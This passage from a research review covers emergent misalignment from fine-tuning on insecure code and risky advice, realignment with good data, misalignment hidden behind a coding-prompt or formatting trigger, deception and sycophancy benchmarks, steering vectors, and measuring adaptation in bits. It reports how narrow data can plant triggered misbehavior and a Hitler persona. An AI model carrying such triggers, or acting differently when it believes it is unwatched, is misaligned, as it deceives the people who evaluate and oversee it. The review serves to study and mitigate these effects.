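The size of each update matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3 percent of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7 percent of the coding skill, and the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure versions shrank by 76.5 percent. Counting examples, or examples multiplied by passes, would not capture this difference.

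Early stopping works only if the model learns the task before misalignment appears. With medical advice, misalignment appeared at 38.6 percent progress on average, compared with 93 percent for code, and no model could keep 90 percent of the task while avoiding misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They tried several learning-rate schedules, and none gave meaningfully better alignment at an equal or lower training loss. Early stopping therefore looks like a reasonable precaution when the training task is far from the behaviors at risk, as with code, but not like a general solution.

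Examples also differ in how much they contribute to the broader effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that removing one selection of 20 percent of the bad examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points. Removing another selection of the same size raised it by 10 points, so some bad examples apparently weaken the effect.

A small number of examples can change a model's behavior broadly if they all point to the same thing. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 for seven passes on a mixture of 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. When asked its name, the model said it was Hitler 31 percent of the time, and 11 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But it had learned to respond this way only when the prompt included a formatting instruction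 that all 90 examples shared, and it behaved normally without that instruction.

### Undoing the change with good examples

A narrow set of good examples may be able to reverse broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 updates on four examples each, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5 percent.

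The good health advice mostly suppressed the spread of harmful behavior beyond code, and the model corrected with it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Some behaviors in a wider set of harmful ones had not fully returned to normal after 180 updates.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested more combinations of good and bad data. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) to make 12 datasets of 4,100 training prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. The researchers misaligned models with the bad answers from each dataset, then retrained them on good answers from each. Most kinds of good data cut misalignment to near zero on 240 prompts from many subjects, whichever task's data had caused it.

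In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt how much the good content of the examples contributes. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply within 40 safe examples, and the model then seemed resistant to risky advice, staying aligned through the second round.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but the results they describe in detail mainly show that the model lost its immunity to risky advice. Length could matter because a model can fit longer answers by moving away from the style of the risky answers, and the harmful behavior may be tied to that style.

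| Experiment | Bad training data | Good training data | Number of good examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Insecure code | Secure code | 140 | 0.1% misaligned |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Insecure code | Health advice | 140 | 0.5% misaligned |
| Askin and colleagues, open models | 12 kinds | 12 kinds | – | Mostly near zero |
| Rao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | Risky financial advice | Longer, safe financial advice | 40 | Sharp drop; length was a confounder |
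| Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o | Insecure code | Helpful chat answers | 10,000 | Near zero, but 0.41% with a coding prompt |

Length probably doesn't explain the secure-code result, because secure and insecure answers to the same request should look similar. A surface explanation is harder to rule out for the health advice, which differs from code in format and content. The model could have recovered partly because it was trained to answer ordinary questions in ordinary prose. A useful control would be to train the misaligned model on 140 examples of bad health advice in the same format and at the same length. If the misalignment still fell, the quality of the advice would not be the cause.

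Later training also erases good behavior. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the advantage disappeared. Some realignment may therefore be ordinary forgetting. But OpenAI's model recovered after only 140 examples, which suggests that forgetting isn't the whole explanation. The models and behaviors were too different for a firm comparison.

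Good data can clearly reduce misaligned answers to ordinary questions, since several groups found this with different models and training data. Whether a few dozen examples are usually enough is less certain, because the strongest evidence, the secure-code experiment, involved only one model. Rao and colleagues' own result undermines the idea that a realigned model resists further bad training.

A model can also keep some of the change while showing almost no misalignment on a standard test. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful chat answers, which brought its misalignment rate close to zero. When they told it to fill in a template and write its answers as Python strings, as in the insecure-code data, the rate was about ten times as high. It was still only 0.41 percent, so the retraining had removed most of the problem.

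Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid much more of the misalignment. When 90 percent of the data was insecure code and 10 percent was helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time without the coding prompt. With the prompt, the rate was 25 percent, and it was still 22.3 percent when only 20 percent of the data was insecure code. The chat examples seem to have taught the model when to behave well. A test that leaves out the context of the bad examples would miss nearly all of this misalignment.

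### Predicting which questions change

Emergent misalignment affects some questions much more than others, and researchers can partly predict which ones before the harmful training starts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged the activations at one layer. They then measured the cosine distance between that average and the activations for each of 822 test prompts. All the test prompts came from real users and could plausibly receive a harmful answer.

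After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern isn't explained by those prompts being riskier to begin with.

The correlation makes the predictions look more precise than they are. Li and colleagues put prompts with similar distances into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the result from the layer that worked best, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

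Zhang and colleagues predicted the alignment score for each question after fine-tuning from the model's activations before fine-tuning. They measured how strongly the activations for each question pointed along 150 random directions, then fitted a regression from those values to the scores. On questions left out of the fit, the predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores. The rest must come from things like the choice of training data and randomness in the answers and the judge's scores.

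Some of the predictable part may come from how much freedom a question allows. It is easier to give a harmful answer to a request for investment advice than to a request to summarize a passage about mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a model rate how much room each prompt left for harm, without seeing any answers, and prompts with more room had higher misalignment rates. Li and colleagues found that open-ended prompts were also closer to the advice datasets, which makes the two explanations hard to separate for those datasets. They found no such link with insecure code, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

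The form of the examples matters as well as their subject. Li and colleagues converted datasets between advice and code while keeping the content. For instance, a question about the model's favorite music became a request to write a function that returns it. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5 percent.

In Askin and colleagues' grid of tasks and subjects, misalignment spread more strongly across subjects within a task than across tasks within a subject. For example, training a model on bad medical tutoring would typically affect its finance tutoring more than its summaries of medical texts. If harmless habits spread the same way, training a model on a person's emails to colleagues would change the emails it writes to their family more than the reports it writes to the same colleagues.

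### Separating spread from loss of ability

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at answering questions in general, and a judge may mistake a confused or ignorant answer for a malicious one. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures these things separately. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy, and leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior, the score is

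shift = (rate after training − rate before training) / (1 − rate before training)

A rise from 60 to 80 percent therefore counts as 0.5, half of the remaining distance to 100 percent. The benchmark also measures how often a model refuses or gives incoherent answers, and how well it does on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The table shows averages over 13 harmful training sets. The last two columns are changes in percentage points.

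| Model | Average shift | Deception shift | Ability | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
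| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Loss of ability may explain part of Ministral's high score, but it can't explain the general pattern. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-largest shift but lost less than 2 points of ability, and three of the models with smaller shifts became slightly more capable and still gave more harmful answers. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly shifted.

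The loss of coherence is a bigger problem for these comparisons. The benchmark scores behavior only on coherent answers, so it excludes many more of Qwen3 8B's answers after training than before, and the remaining answers may not be typical. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a second run can turn out differently.

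Qwen3.8 27B barely changed, but this may not mean it is safer. In 48 of its 64 layers, the LoRA updates did not reach the part that carries information between tokens, so the training may have had less effect on it.

Across the 104 trained models, the rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift on the benchmark, but it was a poor guide to which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

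## Whether the model learns the intended behavior or a surface feature

When Rao and colleagues realigned a model, the safe answers were also the longer ones, so the model could have learned from either property. Any small set of examples contains coincidences like this. Researchers find out which property a model uses by building examples in which the intended behavior and a surface feature always occur together, then testing the model on inputs where they don't.

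### Examples that fit two rules

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues put 16 labeled texts in a prompt. In one version, the eight texts labeled 1 were positive movie reviews and the eight labeled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. They tested the model on 1,200 texts for which sentiment and topic give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. A model that always labels by sentiment scores 100 percent by the sentiment rule and 0 by the topic rule, and a score of 50 means no overall preference.

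The experiments date from January 2023 and used two versions of GPT-3, the original and one trained to follow instructions. Both were much more likely to label text by sentiment than by topic, length, final punctuation or the presence of words like "food". On comments that could be toxic, neither version clearly favored one feature. The versions differed most on pairs of sentences, where the intended rule was whether one sentence logically followed from the other. The original instead labeled 87.9 percent of the test items by whether the text came from a government document or from fiction, compared with 28.7 percent for the version trained to follow instructions.

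### Random labels and identical labels

An earlier experiment had suggested that models hardly use the labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples and replaced every label with a random one from the same set of labels. They tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes usually lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly.

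The examples helped mostly by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. These are surface features, but they were enough because the models could already do much of the task. Random labels also follow no other rule, so ignoring them is sensible. Consistently wrong labels are a harder test, and the results were mixed. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, while a model trained to learn from examples kept at least 92 percent of its gain from the examples.

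Later work found that models can follow reversed labels. Bigelow and colleagues got a model to swap the sentiment labels for financial texts, but it needed substantially more examples than it had needed to adopt a persona. The evidence on small models conflicts. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with little more than a billion parameters learned reversed labels, while *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models can't do this.

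Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, confirmed the random-label result in newer base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, then gave all eight examples the same label. Qwen3-8B recognized descriptions of dogs 86 percent of the time when the labels were balanced between "cat" and "dog", 42 percent of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and never when all eight were "cat".

"Always answer cat" fits all eight examples, so the model may not have made a mistake. Liu also tried labels from a set of five nonsense words. With these labels, four models gave the nonsense words 42 to 67 percent of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2 percent. Liu considers this inconsistent with Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, but predicting another nonsense word is reasonable after seeing only nonsense words as labels.

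When Liu converted the middle-layer activations of Llama 3.2 1B into word predictions, they favored the right animal almost every time, even with eight "cat" labels. The later layers then replaced that answer with "cat", so the model had apparently recognized the dog and still followed the labels. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) also found that the direct effect of a rule inferred from examples is concentrated at the label positions. Liu's main results are for base models, and the usual chat format reduced the effect in at least one instruction-tuned model.

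### Examples that tell the rules apart

Larger models have the same difficulty when the examples are ambiguous. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?", where the answer could be the capital or the largest city. Adding "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" would rule out the capital.

They show that, under certain assumptions, the error of an ideal learner after N examples is at most

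β × e^(−αN)

where β doesn't depend on N, and α is set by how much evidence an average example provides against the closest competing rule. If both rules predict every example equally well, α is zero and adding more of the same examples doesn't help.

In one test, two Qwen3 models had to name a sport for each country, with eight examples in the prompt. Some prompts used distinctive national sports, which pointed to one rule, and others used sports that fit several rules. The clearer examples raised accuracy from 16 to 56 percent in the 30-billion-parameter model and from 20 to 60 percent in the 235-billion-parameter one. Better examples therefore helped far more than a model nearly eight times as large. Part of the gain may have come from the clearer examples being more similar to the test answers.

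### Answer letters in steering vectors

In contrast pairs, too, a surface feature can coincide with the intended behavior. If the answer that shows the behavior is always option A, a CAA vector will partly encode the letter. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* by randomizing the letters and, where the options were "Yes" and "No", balancing those as well.

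"Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors" tested contrastive activation addition (CAA) on 40 datasets, most of them about personas or attitudes, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. A typical dataset had 1,000 questions, each with two answer options. The paper used 40 percent of each dataset to build a steering vector, 10 percent to choose settings and the rest for testing. For each test question, it applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the gap between the two answers' scores. A negative slope means that the vector pushed the answer the wrong way. This happened for some questions in every dataset, and for almost half the questions in several.

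Answer letters explain part of this. Suppose a vector raises the score of the wanted answer by b because of its content, and also raises the score of B relative to A by c, regardless of what the options say. The slope is then b + c when the wanted answer is B and b − c when it is A. If c is larger than b, half of a balanced test set moves the wrong way, although the average effect is still b. This would produce two clusters of slopes, which Tan and colleagues saw in some datasets, including one about preferring immediate rewards.

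In some datasets, the letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" accounted for much of the variation between questions, but in others they left most of it unexplained. "Yes" was usually easier to steer toward than "No", while the favored letter depended on the dataset. Balancing the pairs hadn't solved the problem, because although it cancels a constant difference between the letters when the vector is averaged, the vector can still affect each letter differently when the model answers.

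Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." In other tests, they built the vector with a system prompt that encouraged the behavior and applied the vector when the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompt were usually easy to steer with other prompts too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts that produced similar behavior without steering. This is a drawback because people mostly use steering to get behavior that a model doesn't normally show.

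The same datasets tended to be hard for both models (correlation 0.77), so collecting better pairs may help more than switching models. All these tests used two-choice questions, and COLD-Steer's results show that a vector can do well on those while barely changing the model's free-form text.

### Writing preferences in new tasks

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering vectors for 36 writing preferences on free-text generation. For each preference, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote everyday questions, along with instructions to show or avoid the style. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B then wrote about 5,000 answers, and a judge model removed those that didn't match their instructions. The researchers built each vector from the difference in average activations between answers that showed the style and answers that avoided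 it, then tuned the vector's layer and strength.

Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone were among the ten most successful preferences in both models. Rhymes, screenplays, tweets, third-person narration, question-and-answer format and conditional sentences were among the ten least successful. The successful styles mostly affect the whole response or are already common in model output. A steering vector adds the same shift at every token, so it suits a formal tone better than rhyme, which matters only at the end of a line.

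The researchers then applied the vectors to 125 summaries and 100 emails from PLUME, a benchmark for personalized writing. Many preferences became weaker, more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. The vectors had probably captured features of answering short questions as well as the styles. The size of the loss is uncertain because the researchers used different judges and scales for the two settings.

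Combining two vectors also weakened both preferences. The table shows the text's coherence score and the average drop in style score compared with using each vector alone. Both scores are on a 100-point scale, and the researchers considered text with a coherence score below 75 somewhat incoherent.

| Method of combining | Qwen: drop in style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: drop in style | Llama: coherence |
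|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove overlap, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Apply at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

With four preferences, most methods no longer produced the requested styles, partly because averaging gives each vector half the weight when there are two and a quarter when there are four, unless the overall strength increases. With the equal-length methods, coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added vectors, so those methods might have stayed coherent at a higher overall strength.

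### What style training also changed

Even when a model learns the intended style, its other behavior can change. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter Korean answers with fewer lists. A first set of 2,992 examples hardly changed the model because they were nearly indistinguishable from its usual output. With the same training settings, 519 examples that enforced the style cut the share of answers with bullet points from 97.3 to 0.6 percent and the median length from about 1,480 characters to 152.

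Han then measured two behaviors that the examples weren't meant to affect. One was how often the model answered socially loaded questions that didn't include enough information to answer. The correct response was "unknown", but the original model named someone 18.6 percent of the time.

To test whether the style caused any change, Han trained controls on the same 519 prompts with different answers. The neutral control used the original long answers, and the second used those answers cut to the length of the styled ones. The third used short answers that kept expressions of doubt and clarifying questions. Han trained each version three times.

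| Training answers | Median length of new answers, in characters | Average change in answer rate, in points | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long originals | 1,294 | −1.53 | −1.60 to −1.39 |
| Originals cut short | 1,306 | −0.49 | −0.87 to −0.01 |
| Styled | 115 | +0.82 | +0.46 to +1.34 |
| Short, with doubts kept | 195 | −0.48 | −2.52 to +1.71 |

The controls matter because only one of the three styled runs clearly differed from the original model, which made that comparison inconclusive. The gap between the styled and neutral versions was much clearer, at 2.34 points (95 percent interval 1.18 to 3.60). The form of the training answers therefore affected how often the model answered. When it answered more often, it also gave more stereotyped answers, but their share of all its answers barely changed.

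Han couldn't determine which feature of the answers was responsible. The control that cut the original answers short also removed many of their doubts and clarifying questions, so it changed more than length. It also didn't make the model's own answers shorter, probably because the shortened training answers began exactly like the originals and only stopped sooner. The last control's results varied too much between runs to be useful.

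The other behavior was including warnings in investment advice, such as that the customer could lose the money invested. After style training, the share of required warnings that appeared fell from 27.6 to 6.1 percent, according to the stricter of two automatic detectors. Han then told the original and styled models how long their answers should be. They showed no clear difference at 100 or 200 characters, and the styled model was only 3 to 5 points behind at 400 or 800. Making the original model write less can therefore reproduce most of the loss. These results are less certain than those on loaded questions, because Han couldn't confirm afterward which model had produced each set of answers.

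Short answers can still include the warnings. After further training on 1,076 examples that contained the warnings, the rate rose to 94.5 percent, and the answers stayed short.

### What the remedies cost

The more varied examples there are, the fewer irrelevant features they all share by chance. Suppose 20 irrelevant features each appear in a random half of a person's emails. On average, 2.5 will appear in all of three emails, 0.6 in all of five and 0.02 in all of ten. Emails from a single situation share many more features.

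Varied examples help only if they vary in the feature that causes the problem. Liu's nonsense labels varied but did not help the model, and Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters, but their vectors still favored one letter. Variety can also spread unwanted behavior, since emergent misalignment was weaker with fewer distinct examples.

A counterexample, such as one long email signed with initials, directly breaks a chosen coincidence in the examples. In Liu's experiment, changing one label in eight raised accuracy from 0 to 42 percent. Si and colleagues compared counterexamples with other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the two GPT-3 models followed the intended feature when that feature was unusual, such as length or topic.

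| Change to the prompt | Cost | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Labels that name the feature | No new examples | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| A stated rule | One instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| A reason after each example | 16 short explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Counterexamples | 8 of 16 examples replaced | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Eight counterexamples logically rule out the competing feature, but they only brought the instruction-trained model to about 50 percent, which means it preferred neither feature. A single instruction did slightly better, though the most effective method depended on the feature. When the intended rule was whether two sentences contained the same words, the instruction lowered that model's score by 3.8 points and the counterexamples raised it by 12.7. When the rule was whether a text came from a government document or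 from fiction, labels that named these sources raised the score from 28.7 to 95.5 percent.

These models are old, and newer ones can get more from a stated rule. In the number-prediction test by Nguyen and colleagues, a description helped about as much as 35 examples for models that could reason before answering. Han's results also support stating the rule when it is known. A model prompted to give the investment warnings included 94.1 percent of them, almost the same share as the model trained on 1,076 examples.

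Examples can correct a misleading rule if it misleads consistently. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B addition problems written with a multiplication sign, and the model became more confident in the right sums as they added examples. When the sign changed from one example to the next, the model's confidence was still unstable even with 50 examples. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a single wrong example among several could also mislead a model, depending on where the example appeared. The paper suggests that the model represents both rules but sometimes settles on the wrong one.

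Hard negatives instead help specify where the behavior should stop. The best evidence for training on them comes from C3PO, but its hundreds of machine-written prompts per comment included both similar and unrelated requests, so the benefit of hard negatives alone is unclear. Researchers could measure it by replacing 1, 5 or 25 of the unrelated prompts with hard negatives while keeping the number of training examples fixed.

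## How many bits an adaptation takes

Han used 1,076 training examples to restore the investment warnings, but a single instruction in the prompt worked about as well. Counting bits instead of examples makes it possible to measure how much shorter the instruction is. Several groups have measured adaptation in bits, partly to settle an older dispute about how much a language model learns after pretraining.

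### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations. They took most of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote 200 themselves. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 new prompts, people rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65 percent of the time. The model also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

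Zhou and colleagues explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. Two of their other experiments fit this hypothesis. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45 to 76 percent. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT did not rate its answers as more helpful.

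Helpfulness ratings can miss whether an answer is right, however. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples or more and used tests with checkable answers. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. Every doubling of the data therefore multiplied accuracy by the same factor, although this has to stop before accuracy reaches 100 percent. In math, 100 examples fixed most errors of format, but errors of reasoning kept falling as the researchers added thousands more.

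They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, and the math version solved 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers to the same problems 84.4 percent of the time. Preference ratings like these are therefore poor evidence that 1,000 examples are enough for anything beyond style.

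Rising accuracy doesn't refute the hypothesis either, because the extra examples could be drawing out an ability the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the difference between drawing out an ability and creating one matters more than the choice of training method. But the original hypothesis doesn't specify how many examples count as few, or what score shows that a model has an ability.

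### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced these vague terms with a length and a score. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T

The program's length includes only what someone has to add to the model and standard software libraries. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it. The researchers set no cutoff for "short" and instead plot the score against the length. This is compatible with the results of Raghavendra and colleagues, since a short program may be enough for a middling score while a high score may need a much longer one.

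Prompts, training sets and adapters (the added weights that LoRA trains) can all form part of such a program, which makes their lengths comparable.

| What the program contains | What it does before answering | Length of the script alone |
|---|---|---|
| A compressed prompt | Restores the text and puts it before each question | 3,704 bits |
| Compressed training examples | Restores them batch by batch and fine-tunes the model on them | 2,832 bits |
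| A trained adapter | Adds the adapter to the model | 8,376 bits |

Compression makes the first two kinds short. Arithmetic coding can use a language model's predictions to compress a text, storing a token with probability p in −log₂ p bits. If the model gives "72" a probability of 0.99 after "48 + 24 =", storing it takes about 0.015 bits. A name with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. The program can restore the text because it runs the same model and gets the same probabilities.

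Text that the model already predicts well therefore takes very few bits to store. A training set compresses further because the program updates the model after each batch and uses the updated model to restore the next batch. The math training set had 395,000 examples and compressed to about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per worked solution. It was expanded from a set of 7,500 problems, so many of its examples were probably similar, which would also have made it easier to compress.

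### The measured lengths

On GSM8K, the three base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2 percent. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

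Most of those bits are probably code. Most of the shortest programs used prompts, and if these two did as well, the script accounts for 3,704 bits of each. That leaves 654 bits for the math prompt and 288 for the translation prompt. This is too little space to teach arithmetic or French, so the prompts must have drawn on abilities the models already had. Some of the gain may come simply from getting a base model to give the kind of answer the test requires.

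Prompts, including URIAL's combination of instructions and examples, gave the best scores at the shortest program lengths. Fine-tuning on a subset of the data was best at medium lengths, and adapters were best at the longest. Further gains required much longer programs. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4 percent on GSM8K with about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times the length it took to score 6 points lower. Even the longest programs did not score much higher.

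The LIMA data are in the same size range as that longer program. They contain about 750,000 tokens, which would compress to 1.5 million bits if each token took 2 bits. The thousand examples are a long description compared with a good prompt, though they may be few compared with pretraining data.

Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers do after pretraining, makes the programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best math score and 25 million for its best score on following instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either score, because the weights already contained much of the information a user would otherwise have to supply. The effect may be smaller on other tasks, because the developers' training data included material from the training sets for both tests.

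Post-training could also lengthen the program for a behavior that goes against the model's new defaults. Comparing program lengths on Sorensen and colleagues' survey-prediction tasks before and after post-training would test this.

### How loose the upper bounds are

No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so all of these lengths are upper bounds, and some are very loose. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best pretrained math score only with a program of about 50 billion bits. A copy of its weights at 16 bits each is nearly that long, so the program presumably stored the whole fine-tuned model. A program that stored the compressed training data and repeated the same training would rebuild those weights from about 30 million bits. An update can't contain more information than the data, code and random choices that produced it.

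Restricting the adapter during training can give a much shorter description. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built an adapter out of fixed pieces of the model's own weight matrices and fixed random numbers, then trained only 13 multipliers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. Reinforcement learning with this adapter raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83 percent.

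The 208 bits leave out the code that builds the adapter. Much of the improvement on GSM8K may also come from the format of the answers, because Morris and colleagues list a score of 88.2 percent for the same untrained model under a different test setup. In that setup, training 13 numbers raised the average score on six math tests from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for training the whole model. The figures for the untrained and fully trained models came from another group's tests, so part of the difference could come from how each group ran them.

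Compressing an adapter after training gives a much larger figure. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) looked for the smallest file that kept 90 percent of an ordinary LoRA's improvement on new text. For math data, the file for Qwen2.5 7B took 0.41 bits per number in the adapter. An adapter of that kind has about 40 million numbers, so the total is around 16 million bits. The two teams used different versions of the model and measured improvement differently, but these differences can hardly explain a gap between 208 bits and 16 million. The length depends heavily on how the researchers looked for a short description.

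The number of bits also depends on the model. For the same math data, David and colleagues needed 1.03 bits per number in a version of Qwen2.5 7B specialized for math, 2.5 times as many as in the general version. The ranking of datasets by length also changed between models. A figure in bits therefore describes a combination of model, data and method rather than the size of a behavior.

Not all the bits in an update are useful. In another experiment, David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on math problems with the right answers but with explanations taken from other problems. Its GSM8K score fell from 77.6 to 23.7 percent. Compressing the damaged update aggressively, with no further training, raised the score to 82.9 percent, above where it started. The compression apparently removed more of the harm than of the benefit. Part of the recovery came from making the whole update smaller, since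 scaling down an uncompressed version also recovered much of the accuracy.

### Skills, values and the choice of score

The definition requires a score, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose tasks that software can score, such as math problems with right answers and translations with references. The instruction-following test, which includes rules such as using only lowercase letters, comes closest to a behavioral change. None of the tasks involves a value such as honesty or a habit such as flattering users less.

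For those, a judge would usually assign the score, and the shortest program would be whatever gets a good score in the fewest bits. If GPT-4o judged math answers, that could be a program that makes the model sound like a friendly assistant but get most of the problems wrong.

The score also covers only inputs from the task. A program that made the model treat every message as a math problem could do well on GSM8K and be useless for anything else. Including hard negatives in the task would fix this, but the program might then need extra bits to specify when the behavior should not apply.

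### Few bits can take many examples to find

A program's length does not measure the search that produced it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters on the full datasets, but counted only the adapter and the script toward the length. Morris and colleagues found their 13 numbers by going through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, or 90,000 graded attempts. They repeated this with several learning rates and kept the best result. The 13 numbers fit in 26 bytes, but finding them took far more than a few examples.

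The number of bits and the number of examples differ even in very simple cases. The table applies when the learner already knows which possibilities to consider and all of them are equally likely.

| What the learner has to find out | Bits needed to state it | Examples needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person always signs emails with initials or always with a full name | 1 | 1 |
| Whether 45 or 55 percent of the person's emails are short | 1 | About 270 |
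| An eight-digit account number | 26.6 | 1 |
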